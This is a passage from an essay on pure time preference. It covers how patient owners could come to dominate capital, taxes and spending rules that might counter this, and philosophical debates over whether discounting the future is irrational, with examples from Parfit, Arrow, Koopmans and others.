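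High returns can also make up for impatience. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to keep an advantage, because some of the best investments are in private companies that small savers cannot buy. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. With logarithmic utility, the wealth of an owner with ρ = 3% who earns 2 percentage points more than everyone else grows as fast as that of an owner with ρ = 1% who earns the ordinary return. Some of the richest owners in the long run may therefore be impatient people who started out rich.

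### Taxes and spending rules

Governments could interrupt the process, but a flat tax would not be enough. If it took half of all income from capital, then with logarithmic utility the wealth of both the owner with ρ = 1% and the owner with ρ = 3% would grow more slowly, but the gap between their growth rates would still be 2 points a year. Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about a flat tax on consumption that the government pays back in equal amounts. Where large investors have an advantage, this tax slows the concentration of capital but does not prevent it in the limit. They want a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes. In the example, if the richer owner had to pay an extra 2% of her wealth each year, and neither owner changed how much they spent, their shares of wealth would stop changing.

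Albrecht objects that savers can escape even a worldwide tax by not saving. As long as production still needs workers, the resulting shortage of capital lowers wages. When savers differ in patience, the least patient would presumably stop saving first, so a badly designed tax might leave more patient savers holding the remaining capital.

Owners can also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, but after only a year at 100 per cent. A country that attracted capital this quickly might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and have no need to fear sanctions.

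A minimum spending rule limits thrift directly. If everyone had to spend at least 5 per cent of their wealth each year, the wealth of owners who would have chosen to spend 1 per cent and 3 per cent would grow equally fast, and patience would bring no advantage. But Trammell and Patel warn that the present 5 per cent minimum for foundations would be close to meaningless if returns were many times higher. Consumers with θ above 1 spend more of their wealth when returns are high. At a return of 50 per cent, someone with ρ = 1% and θ = 2 would spend about a quarter of her wealth each year, and the wealth of a foundation that spent only the minimum would grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than hers. The rule would also need a definition of spending, because owners might choose forms that are close to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz fears that they would destroy resources on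 a vast scale to comply.

Trammell and Patel think that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to the people with the most children after all. Selection would then act on patience mainly through family size, and it is uncertain whether this would raise or lower patience.

Whether anyone will intervene depends on who holds power once most people's work is no longer needed. Trammell and Patel are fairly hopeful, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They add that people whose work isn't needed might still have a say because they could do great damage, for example with biological weapons. Kulveit replied that such weapons endanger humans more than a state that runs on machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would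 have a reason to want fewer people. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep control, and otherwise expects those who have taken control to do whatever suits them.

### How long it takes

Rapid economic growth does not necessarily speed up selection. If owners have logarithmic utility, the speed depends only on the gap in ρ. If they save fixed shares of their income instead, higher returns speed it up greatly. An owner who saves 90 per cent of her income, starting with the same wealth as one who saves 80 per cent of his, needs about 920 years to become a hundred times as rich as him at a return of 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, she needs about 92 years.

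Starting positions also matter. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half owned 1 per cent. If its holdings grew 2 percentage points a year faster, an average household in the poorest half would need almost 400 years to catch up with an average one in the richest 1 per cent.

When owners start with equal wealth, most of the change comes early. Suppose there are four owners, with ρ at 0, 0.1, 1 and 3 per cent. Their wealth-weighted average ρ is about 1 per cent at first, 0.11 per cent after 200 years and just under 0.07 per cent after 300. At that last rate, a benefit a thousand years away counts about half as much as the same benefit today. Without the two most patient owners, the average would never fall below 1 per cent.

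Three centuries is a long time for a system of property law to survive, though it is short for biological evolution. If a war or revolution divided all wealth equally every 150 years, an owner with a 2-point advantage over a single rival would still hold 95 per cent of their combined wealth just before each division. An owner with an advantage of a tenth of a point would hold only 54 per cent, so very patient owners would never drive out slightly less patient ones.

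## Whether preferring the present is a mistake

If competition did produce owners with a ρ near zero, many philosophers would say these owners had stopped making a mistake. In the *Protagoras*, Plato recommends an "art of measurement" to correct for the way pleasures look larger when they are close. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, places the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in the same tradition. Sidgwick's rule was that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He accepted favouring a present good because it was more certain, or saving for years when one expected to enjoy things more, and objected only to favouring a good because of its date.

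The early economists mostly agreed that preferring the present is a mistake. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that a being of "perfect good sense and foresight" would allow for uncertainty but not for delay. Pigou blamed the preference on a defective "telescopic faculty", and Ramsey blamed it on a weak imagination. Ramsey also called discounting "ethically indefensible" in the paper that contains his argument about the two classes. John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but accepted his view of prudence. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes Rawls's remark that avoiding pure time preference is "a feature of the rational".

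This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender recounts that most economists of Jevons's period saw impatience as a character flaw, especially common among the labouring poor (and, for Jevons, the Irish). Irving Fisher was unusual in accepting that poverty makes impatience partly rational, because it makes present needs more urgent. Some of the impatience the others condemned may have been a sensible response to hardship.

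### The argument from arbitrariness

In her book *Time Biases* (2018), Sullivan relies on a principle about arbitrary differences. The argument has three premises:

1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. How far away a good is in time, apart from anything that goes with the delay, is an arbitrary difference.
3. A near-biased person's preferences depend on it.

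It follows that near bias is irrational. The third premise is true by definition, so the dispute is about the other two.

A well-known example from Parfit supports the first. A man minds pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a scratch on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Most people think something is wrong with him, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week does not affect how bad a pain is.

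Callender thinks the first premise is too strong. Someone who can go to the same opera this month or next has to choose, and he sees nothing wrong with her choosing this month for no further reason. But she loses nothing by that choice, whereas a person with ρ = 3% would choose one evening at the opera now over two in 24 years. A neutralist, someone who thinks reason requires temporal neutrality, could allow the first choice and still object to the second.

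The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The impatient person cannot point to anything about the later evenings that makes them worse. The music will sound as good, and when those evenings come they will be as present as tonight is now. She can reply that their distance is itself her reason and that some reasons need no further justification, but the man who ignores Tuesdays could defend his preference in the same way.

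She has a better answer if the premise means only that no date is special in itself. Unlike the man who ignores Tuesdays, someone who discounts at a constant rate follows that rule, because the weight she gives a day depends only on how far away it is. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives discounting at a constant rate from two premises that neutralists accept. That constant rate could be 3 per cent as well as zero. To rule out 3 per cent, the neutralist has to claim that distance from the present never matters in itself, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

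### Paying and being repaid

Most people think it reasonable to care more about their own dinner than about a stranger's equally good one. If it can matter who gets a good, perhaps it can also matter when they get it. Sidgwick saw that an egoist who asks why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's must also explain why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

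In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), David Brink uses compensation to explain why a person may favour herself over others but should not favour some of her own years over the rest. A woman who skips tonight's dinner for a better one next year gets the benefit herself, but if she skips it for a stranger, she gets nothing back unless the stranger compensates her. Robert Nozick used this contrast against utilitarians, who would balance one person's losses against another's gains.

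Brink responds to the objection that one self goes hungry tonight while a different self eats next year. He argues that a momentary self does not last long enough to act or to receive anything. A longer stretch of a life, such as the woman in her thirties, does last long enough, but it overlaps with countless others, and nothing determines which of them should benefit in return. He grants that these stretches exist, like the strands of a rope, but thinks the whole person is more naturally seen as the one who acts and benefits.

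This shows that her sacrifice need not be a loss to her, but it is less clear that she has to weigh every year equally. She can agree that she will get a better dinner next year and still say that it counts for less from her point of view tonight. Brink also distinguishes neutrality, which permits any trade that raises the lifetime total, from a looser impartiality between times. Someone who spread good things evenly over her life, or who gave priority to her worst years, would be impartial but not neutral.

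A person also can't be compensated after death, so Brink's argument gives an heir with a human lifespan no reason to give up dinner tonight so that someone else can eat in a thousand years.

### Plans that defeat themselves

Another way to criticize impatience is to accept the impatient person's values and ask whether she can act on them without frustrating herself. Suppose Dora is choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, where dollars are units of well-being, and she divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + 0.2t.

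| When the $100 is due | Value of the $100 to Dora | Value of $110 a day later | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| In 5 days | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| Today | 100 | 91.67 | $100 |

A month ahead she plans to wait for the larger sum, but in the last five days she changes her mind. A trader who understood this could make money from her. If she holds a claim to $100 in 30 days, she will pay 50 cents now to exchange it for $110 in 31 days. Thirty days later she will pay $5 to change back, since $95 today is worth more to her than $110 tomorrow. She ends up with the $100 she began with, having paid the trader $5.50.

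Evan also takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but he discounts at a constant rate, multiplying the value of a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay, so he prefers the $100 however far off the two dates are. Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that only a constant rate guarantees this consistency. The trader cannot exploit Evan, yet Evan gives a benefit a year away about one 50-million-billionth of the weight he gives the same benefit today. The argument from reversal is therefore an objection only to discount rates that fall with delay, and not to constant rates, however high.

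Callender doubts that this objection applies even to all discount rates that fall with delay. Dora will switch only if she still discounts in the same way next month. He cites a study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and colleagues, who questioned the same people twice. About 43 per cent changed their ranking of the same dated rewards, but only about half of these had shown Dora's pattern within a single round of questions. Many of the others were short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to revise a plan.

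He adds that Dora loses money only if she meets someone who knows when she will change her mind, and that such people are rare. This is only partly reassuring, because many people pay for a year's gym membership and hardly go, and the gym does not need to know when each of them will give up. Dora can also frustrate her own plans without anyone's help. Brink, following Socrates in the *Protagoras*, distrusts a judgement that a person makes only in the heat of the moment and rejects before and afterwards. This counts against Dora's last-minute switch but not against Evan's choice, which he endorsed in advance.

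Sullivan's second principle, that a rational person always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible, applies to Evan too. A woman of 30 with ρ = 3% would choose one very good week now over two equally good weeks at 60, because the later two together are worth only 0.82 of a week to her. She never regrets the choice in advance, but her life contains one fewer good week. Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, call arguments like this upshot arguments, because they depend on whether a preference makes people worse off.

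But she is worse off only if the goods in a life count equally whenever they occur. Someone who endorses her own ρ will say that she does want her life to go as well as possible, judged from the present. The neutralist thinks a life shouldn't be judged that way, and the arithmetic of the lost week doesn't show which of them is right.

### Weaker ties to a distant self

The most developed defence of impatience is Parfit's argument from weakening psychological connections, which does not appeal to time. The argument, in *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982), rests on the view that being the same person over time consists only in links such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Parfit says it is not irrational to think an important relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree.

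He is clear that this excuses little. His links to himself five minutes from now are not significantly closer than his links to himself in five days, and may be no closer than those in five months or even five years. They weaken noticeably only over something like fifty years. The argument might allow a young woman to neglect her old age somewhat, but it gives her no reason to prefer tonight's dinner to tomorrow's.

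A natural reply is that all of a person's future is equally hers. Parfit answers that all her relatives are equally her relatives, in a sense that includes tenth cousins and even the birds outside the window, yet nobody thinks it irrational to leave more money to her children than to distant relatives. Brink objects that this example is about how one member of a family divides her own property. If the property belonged to the whole family, equal shares would seem right, and he thinks a life belongs to the whole person in the same way.

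Brink also thinks Parfit's argument has an implausible consequence. If weaker links meant less reason for concern, an addict would have less reason to give up his addiction, because recovery would make him a very different person. Yet self-improvement is a standard example of prudence. A defender of Parfit could reply that when someone changes himself, the link between his decision and its result keeps him closely connected to the person he becomes. Brink agrees, but uses the point against Parfit, since it means much of the change in an ordinary life does not weaken the links at all.

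The hardest cases for equal concern involve changing ideals. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his socialist ideals with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away and makes his wife promise not to let his older self revoke it. Equal concern for his whole life seems to require some deference to the older man's wishes. Brink replies that whether he should defer depends on what the ideals are worth. If only the younger man's ideals have merit, he need not compromise, but if both sets are equally good, he should try to accommodate both.

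Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers Parfit's argument the best justification for pure time preference, but thinks it supports only an exploitable kind, because the links between a person's present and future selves fade at different speeds. Suppose half of a woman's links to her future self are everyday memories, which fade by 20 per cent a year, and half are traits of character, which fade by 1 per cent. If her concern follows the share that survives, it falls by 10.5 per cent over the first year. By the twenty-first year the memories are nearly all gone, and her concern falls by only 1.3 per cent.

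She therefore refuses now to wait a year for a reward that is 5 per cent better, but plans to accept the same offer in 20 years. When that time comes, she has new memories and refuses again. In Ahmed's example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She makes two trades, each of which looks good to her at the time, and ends up with 50 on each day. The problem would not arise if all of a person's links faded at the same rate, but nobody's links do. Parfit's defenders could still, like Callender, deny that being open to exploitation makes a preference irrational.

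### Whether preferences answer to reason

David Hume offers a broader defence. He held that reason can assess beliefs but not desires, and that preferring one's own lesser good to a greater one is not contrary to reason. On this view, Evan makes no mistake as long as he knows what he is giving up. Ahmed notes, however, that Hume also traced impatience to a defect in how people think about the future. The two claims are compatible, because people can use reason to correct a poor idea of what next year will be like, even if reason cannot show that their preferences are mistaken once that idea is accurate.

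Hume's view has the unwelcome implication that the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays isn't making a mistake either. Nor does it imply that patience is more rational than impatience, since people who lose their ρ correct an error only if the ρ came from one. Whether losing it was an improvement would then depend on what people would want after full reflection.

Callender's defence is less sweeping. He doubts that anyone can separate pure time preference from discounting for uncertainty, ageing and death. He once had a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, and he suggests that people who know they will age and die are always in a similar position. We would have to imagine creatures who never age to find a preference about time alone, and he does not see why a rule for such creatures should bind us. Nobody tries to separate pure from impure preferences about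 distance in space, such as the dislike of living near a dump because of the smell.

Callender is right that experimenters cannot easily tell why someone wants a reward sooner. But a rule can apply to a preference that observers find hard to detect. The neutralist objects only to whatever part of a person's impatience ageing does not explain. Creatures who hardly age are also more relevant to this question than to Callender's, since some forecasts of very patient owners concern machines that might last for thousands of years. Dale Dorsey has also defended a bias towards the near term as compatible with prudence.

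### Pains in the past

Most people also prefer their pains to be over. Parfit imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation without anaesthetic later today. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

If position in time is arbitrary, this hope looks as irrational as near bias. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that nobody can consistently condemn near bias and excuse the bias towards the future, so anyone who rejects near bias should accept complete temporal neutrality.

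Brink is inclined to agree. He points out that before entering hospital and after leaving, people prefer the shorter operation. They would rather commit a small social blunder tonight than discover they had disgraced themselves yesterday. A father who learns that his daughter's painful illness has already ended in her death feels no relief that her pain is over. In the hospital case, patients also forget their past pain but still dread pain to come. These points show that the bias is narrower than it seems, though Brink is not sure that they defeat it.

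One could treat the two biases differently because near bias leaves people worse off, while nobody can choose a past pain, but this replaces the argument from arbitrariness with the upshot argument. Some philosophers avoid the inconsistency in other ways. Żuradzki, in *Time-biases and Rationality*, reverses the usual view. He finds it very difficult to say which requirement of rationality near bias violates, but argues that future bias violates a basic one. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* holds that future bias is not open to rational criticism, and adds that anyone who accepts this no longer needs to explain why near bias is irrational. Podgorski's survey of the debate, *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), finds it surprisingly hard to justify the distinctions that common sense draws.

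The two biases may also have different causes. Experiments by Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*, did not support a single mechanism for both. An heir with ρ = 0 could have one bias without the other, because ρ measures only how she weighs different times in the future. She might plan for the year 3000 and still prefer a painful dental appointment to be in the past rather than the future.

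### Other people's welfare

Ramsey seems to have cared less about the distant future than he thought a planner should. In a talk to friends in 1925, he said that the world would eventually cool and die, but that the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing". Three years later he called discounting indefensible. A person may feel little about the distant future and still think it wrong to impose that indifference on the people who will live in it.

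The economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argued on moral grounds in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the usual reasons for giving less weight to later people's well-being, such as uncertainty and growing wealth, do not justify discounting for time itself. Effects further away in space are often less certain too, but nobody proposes to discount other people's injuries by a fixed percentage per mile. Callender uses the same comparison with space to defend individuals who discount, but the practical advice is similar, which is to consider the particular reasons for discounting rather than time itself.

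Discount rates matter enormously over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one death now counts for as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now, and at 3 per cent for as much as 2.6 million. *In Defence of Temporal Discounting in Longtermist Ethics*, a forum post, repeats the objection that if well-being loses 1 per cent of its value each year, Cleopatra's interests outweigh those of everyone alive today. Her interests would actually count for as much as those of about 760 million people today, so the example needs someone who lived some 2,300 years ago, but this correction hardly makes the conclusion more attractive.

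This objection works only if one scale applies to everyone at all times. A discounter can say that the weights depend on who is deciding. We may give most weight to our own time, as Cleopatra could to hers, without anyone having to think that her headaches mattered more than a modern famine. The more careful defences of a positive rate are based on reasons of this kind, which philosophers call agent-relative.

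Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that morality does not require people to sacrifice themselves without limit, and that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight. Otherwise it might have to save an enormous share of its income for its successors. However, this argument does not fully justify a constant rate of time preference, ρ. It gives a generation a reason to favour itself over all later ones, but not to favour its grandchildren over people living a thousand years from now.

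In *The only ethical argument for positive delta* ("delta" is another name for ρ), Mogensen offers a reason to favour the grandchildren. People have stronger duties to close relatives than to distant ones, and each later generation of descendants is less closely related to people alive now. He applies this to humanity as a whole and considers whether this discounting is obligatory or merely permissible.

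Kinship probably cannot support a constant discount rate forever. Suppose a mother gives her child ten times the weight of a stranger, and each later generation half the weight of the one before. About a century after her child's generation, her descendants would count no more than strangers, and it would be odd for her to care about them even less. Her discount rate would be Rogers's 2.4 per cent a year until then and zero afterwards. Mogensen may avoid this problem when the whole living generation decides together, because there are then no living strangers to set a lower limit. He would still have to explain why a very distant relationship should count for almost nothing, rather than just less than a close one.

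In *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, Woo (2013) argues that the social discount rate should be positive because some upheaval might radically reconstruct society. Even if that is a good reason to discount, it concerns uncertainty and would apply equally to a planner with ρ = 0.

Caring less about one's own distant future can benefit other people. Sung argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that we ought to care more about the present condition of others than about our own distant-future condition. If so, a young person should sometimes give up part of her comfort in old age to relieve other people's suffering today.

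### Which kinds of impatience the arguments reach

Dora's behavior is the hardest to defend, because she defeats plans that she made with full knowledge of what waiting would involve. This criticism does not depend on how much the future ought to matter, and it does not apply to people who change their plans because their circumstances have changed.

Evan is consistent, so an objection to him must claim that mere distance in time is arbitrary. That claim is easy to believe at his rate. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), a blog post, describes Parfit's imaginary Proximus, who would accept intense pain later to avoid mild pain now, and nearly everyone agrees that Proximus is irrational. That verdict is harder to apply to mild impatience within an ordinary life. Someone with ρ = 3% would accept a pain twice as bad to avoid one now only if the worse pain were at least 24 years away, and Parfit's weakening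 links might excuse some of that impatience.

Over longer periods, the same 3 per cent rate makes her choose as Proximus does. If she lived for centuries, she would escape a pain tonight by accepting one nearly 370 times as bad in 200 years. Anyone who finds Proximus irrational should therefore be more suspicious of a constant ρ in a very long-lived agent than of the same ρ in a human being.

The arguments against a constant discount rate are stronger when the later benefits go to other people, because no one repays those people for what they lose. These arguments still allow some partiality towards one's own generation or children. A woman may feed her family tonight before she provides for strangers in the year 3000, but that partiality does not justify counting a stranger in 3000 for less than a stranger in 2900.

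## What happens to present enjoyment when saving wins

If an owner gives the present no more weight than any other time, how much she enjoys it depends on the curvature of her utility (θ), the return on her savings, and how long she expects to exist. She might keep postponing enjoyment, because her fortune can always grow a little more before she spends it and any one evening is a tiny part of the time she cares about.

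### What a patient owner spends

Take an owner with no wages whose wealth earns a constant return r for ever. By the Ramsey equation, her consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ on her best plan. If she spends a fixed fraction m of her wealth each year, the wealth itself grows at r − m. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

m = [ρ + (θ − 1)r]/θ.

With θ = 1 the return drops out, so she spends the fraction ρ, which goes to zero as ρ does. With a higher θ she goes on spending even at ρ = 0. An extra pound will do little for her once she is much richer, so she takes part of the coming wealth early. At a return of 4 per cent, the formula gives these shares of wealth spent each year:

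| θ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3% | 3.7% |

An owner with zero time preference still consumes in her early years, but less than an impatient owner would. If she (ρ = 0) and a less patient owner (ρ = 3%) both have θ = 2 and start with £1 million, she spends £20,000 in the first year and he spends £35,000. Her spending grows by 2 per cent a year and his by half a per cent, so after about 37 years she overtakes him and spends more from then on.

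If the economy stops growing, the patient owner no longer has to hold back her spending. In Becker's steady state the return equals her ρ, so the formula gives m = r and she spends everything her capital earns. Hansson and Stuart's most patient families likewise end up consuming more than their rivals. Patient agents give up consumption only while capital is still accumulating, though in an economy that grows for ever it never stops accumulating.

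### A long but finite horizon

The zero in the table's first row means never spending anything, which can't be a sensible plan for anyone who values consumption. It is the limit that sensible plans approach as their horizons lengthen. Suppose an owner with logarithmic utility and ρ = 0 plans for T years and cares about nothing afterwards. Her best plan is to divide her present wealth into T equal parts, one for each year, and invest each part until its year comes. She therefore spends 1/T of her wealth in the first year, or a thousandth if T is 1,000.

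With £10 million invested at 4 per cent, the thousand-year planner starts by spending £10,000 a year and the million-year planner starts by spending £10. Each planner divides today's wealth equally among all its years, so each year's share is small, and later shares buy more only because they have had longer to grow. The million-year planner's annual spending reaches £10,000 after about 176 years and £400,000 after about 270. Two bad centuries at the start are like one bad week in an 80-year human life for an agent that lasts a million years, but a human founder would live her whole life within them.

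Nobody can live on £10 a year, so a more realistic utility function would put survival first. She could set aside £250,000, only a fortieth of her fortune, which at 4 per cent would pay £10,000 a year for ever, though she would still live austerely.

How little a patient owner spends depends heavily on θ, the curvature of utility. With θ = 2 and the same 4 per cent return, the thousand-year and the million-year planner both spend about 2 per cent of their wealth in the first year. But if wealth earns nothing, θ makes no difference. Every owner with ρ = 0 then spends 1/T of that wealth in the first year, because a fixed stock has to last T years.

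### When every plan can be improved

Now suppose there is no last year. An owner with θ = 1 and ρ = 0 earns 4 per cent and spends 2 per cent of her wealth annually. If she cuts her spending to 1 per cent of wealth, her consumption halves at once, but after 69 years it is higher than it would have been, and it stays higher for ever. If she then cuts to half a per cent, her consumption overtakes the 1 per cent plan after 139 years. Someone who counts all years equally should apparently welcome every such cut, yet the cuts lead towards spending nothing, which is the worst plan of all.

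Over endless years, many different plans have infinite total utility, so comparing totals doesn't show which is best. Ramsey instead measured how far each plan falls short of bliss. Among other objections, Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, argued that the sum may fail to converge even under the policy Ramsey recommended, so "the best plan" may have no meaning.

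In 1965 the Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans studied the problem through what he called logical experiments, combining various criteria for the best growth path with a very simple model of production. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he found that zero was the smallest discount rate for which a best path exists. In his model the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, so extra saving eventually adds nothing to consumption, and further cuts in present consumption stop improving the plan. With a negative discount rate, which gives later years more weight than earlier ones, the model has no best plan.

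Koopmans called this result a "close escape for virtue" because it avoids favouring earlier generations, but it holds only when the planner counts welfare per head. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and every person counts equally, each year gets 1 per cent more weight than the one before. This is equivalent to a discount rate ρ of −1 per cent on welfare per head, and no best path exists unless the planner discounts each person's welfare by at least 1 per cent a year. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

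He also thought it reasonable to choose between ethical principles by looking at the results of applying them. But the failure here comes from assuming an infinite future, and a planner who discounts people in the year 3000 to avoid it has changed her view of how much they matter to solve a problem that may never arise. If the future is long but finite, a best plan exists at ρ = 0, though it may be very austere.

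### What one generation can be asked to give up

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, used this austerity to argue for discounting. Suppose only the present generation can make a certain investment, and each pound it gives up yields a penny a year for ever. Without time preference, its finite loss is outweighed by the gain to infinitely many generations. So however much of its income the present generation has already given up, it ought to give up more.

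Arrow accepted that this opportunity is artificial, so he also considered an economy in which every generation can invest on the same terms and output is proportional to capital. At ρ = 0, the best plan is to save 1/θ of income whatever the return. The formula for m gives the same result, since an owner who earns r per unit of wealth and spends (θ − 1)r/θ saves the remaining r/θ. The few available estimates put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of income. Arrow found this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and Ramsey had already remarked that his own rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

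At a return of 4 per cent and with θ = 1.5, people would at first live on a third of their income. Their consumption would then grow by 2.7 per cent a year and exceed their original income after about 41 years. The plan would therefore mainly burden those who are adults when it begins, and would make people born 50 years later much better off.

Arrow's remedy was to accept a pure time preference (ρ) of about 1 per cent. In this model, at a 4 per cent return, people would still have to save half of their income. To bring saving down to a fifth, ρ would have to be 2.8 per cent. Anyone who sets ρ according to how much sacrifice seems tolerable may therefore end up discounting much more than Arrow did.

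Another explanation for the heavy saving is that θ, which governs how fast extra consumption loses value as people consume more, is set too low. In *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, Asheim and Buchholz show for three kinds of technology that undiscounted utilitarianism can recommend any efficient path on which consumption never falls, given a suitable utility function. Equal weight for all generations therefore does not by itself demand heavy saving. With θ = 5, people would save only a fifth of their income at ρ = 0. But an extra pound would then be worth only one thirty-second as much to somebody who consumes twice as much, which is hard to believe. A planner who picks θ because she likes the resulting saving rate is also no longer asking how much consumption is worth to people.

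The flat 1 per cent rate simplifies Arrow's view that each generation may favour itself while weighting all later generations equally. No generation can bind its successors, so each has to guess how much the next one will save. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this game in 1968. Under the usual assumptions, its outcome looks like discounting at a constant rate, although no generation actually discounts that way.

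This defence of present enjoyment is about fairness between people, so it is weaker when one owner lives through the whole period, making the early sacrifice and receiving the later reward herself. Full automation would make Arrow's simple economy more realistic, because output would be roughly proportional to capital, but by then a third of income might be ample for the owners to live on.

### The wine that keeps improving

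In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed a simpler version of the problem of waiting, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine, unlike ordinary wine, keeps improving forever. Whatever date its owner picks to drink it, a later one would be better, and if she always waits for a later one, she never drinks it.

Discounting can determine when the owner of an improving wine should drink it. Suppose the wine gains a tenth of its original quality each year. An owner with a discount rate (ρ) of 3% should drink it after about 23 years, when its growth in quality has slowed to 3% a year. With ρ = 1% she should wait 90 years, with ρ = 0.1% 990 years, and with ρ = 0 for ever. But if the wine improved by 5% every year, even the most impatient of these owners would wait for ever. *An optimal stopping paradox*, a forum post about an owner who never sells her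 company and so receives nothing, similarly objects that exponential discounting does not stop the procrastination.

Such cases follow a general pattern that *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in an endless series looks right, but the series converges on a choice far worse than the values along the way would suggest. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss several puzzles of this kind in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They defend standard decision theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2009) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*, partly because it would have surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory.

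Committing to a date would help the wine's owner, but she would still have to choose the date. If she commits to drinking the bottle in 50 years, she gets an excellent wine, but she could have had a better one by committing to 51. She has to settle for a date that is good enough. This is compatible with giving all times equal weight, since drinking the wine on any date is still better than never drinking it.

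The wine is also a harder case than most because there is only one bottle. The puzzle would not arise for an owner with θ = 2 whose cellar grew by 4 per cent a year, because they would drink 2 per cent of it every year.

### The donor who never gives

Philanthropists face the same difficulty. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference"), Trammell (2018) imagines that investments return 7 per cent a year and that ordinary investors discount their own future welfare at 2 per cent a year. The cost of producing a unit of welfare must then rise by only 5 per cent a year. A donor who does not discount future welfare (ρ = 0) can therefore do about 2 per cent more good by investing for a year before giving, and about seven times as much by waiting a century.

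For some causes the cost of helping may rise faster than 7 per cent for a time, as the cheapest ways of helping the very poor run out. Over a long future it can't rise faster than 5 per cent on average, because the donor could always give money to ordinary investors for their own consumption. So it seems that she should never give.

Trammell answers that the opportunity to earn such a return will not last. Someone may be about to seize the money, or the world may be about to end. In either case, the donor should give everything away on the last day. Or people may become so rich that few worthwhile investments remain. He limits the argument to donors who want to raise welfare at the time they spend the money and who needn't worry that their values will drift. He also thinks that learning which causes do the most good matters far more to today's donors than any of this.

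Selection for patience would remove the donor's extra 2 per cent, which she earns because other investors are impatient and need a reward for waiting. Once owners with ρ = 0 hold nearly all the capital, the return falls to θg, the rate at which growing wealth reduces the value of an extra pound. A pound given today then does as much good as a pound invested and given later. If owners who save even more push the return below θg, a donor who cares equally about all times should give now.

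Patient donors could wait a very long time before giving. Trammell (2020) argues in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, under standard assumptions, they should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Where less patient donors support the same cause, a patient donor often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidize their later spending. In the meantime, the people she could have helped today go without, so her saving reduces their present enjoyment rather than her own.

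### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes an extreme form of postponement. It suggests that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations are aestivating, as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's waste heat. The universe is cooling, so a civilization that saved its energy for the far future could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. The Earth's mass, converted into energy then, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

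The civilization would not wait forever. Computers might stop benefiting from the cold after some 270 billion years, and the background would stop getting colder after about 1.4 trillion. Sandberg and colleagues note that this avoids "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The universe's final temperature gives their civilization a reason to stop saving and spend, as the last day does for Trammell's donor.

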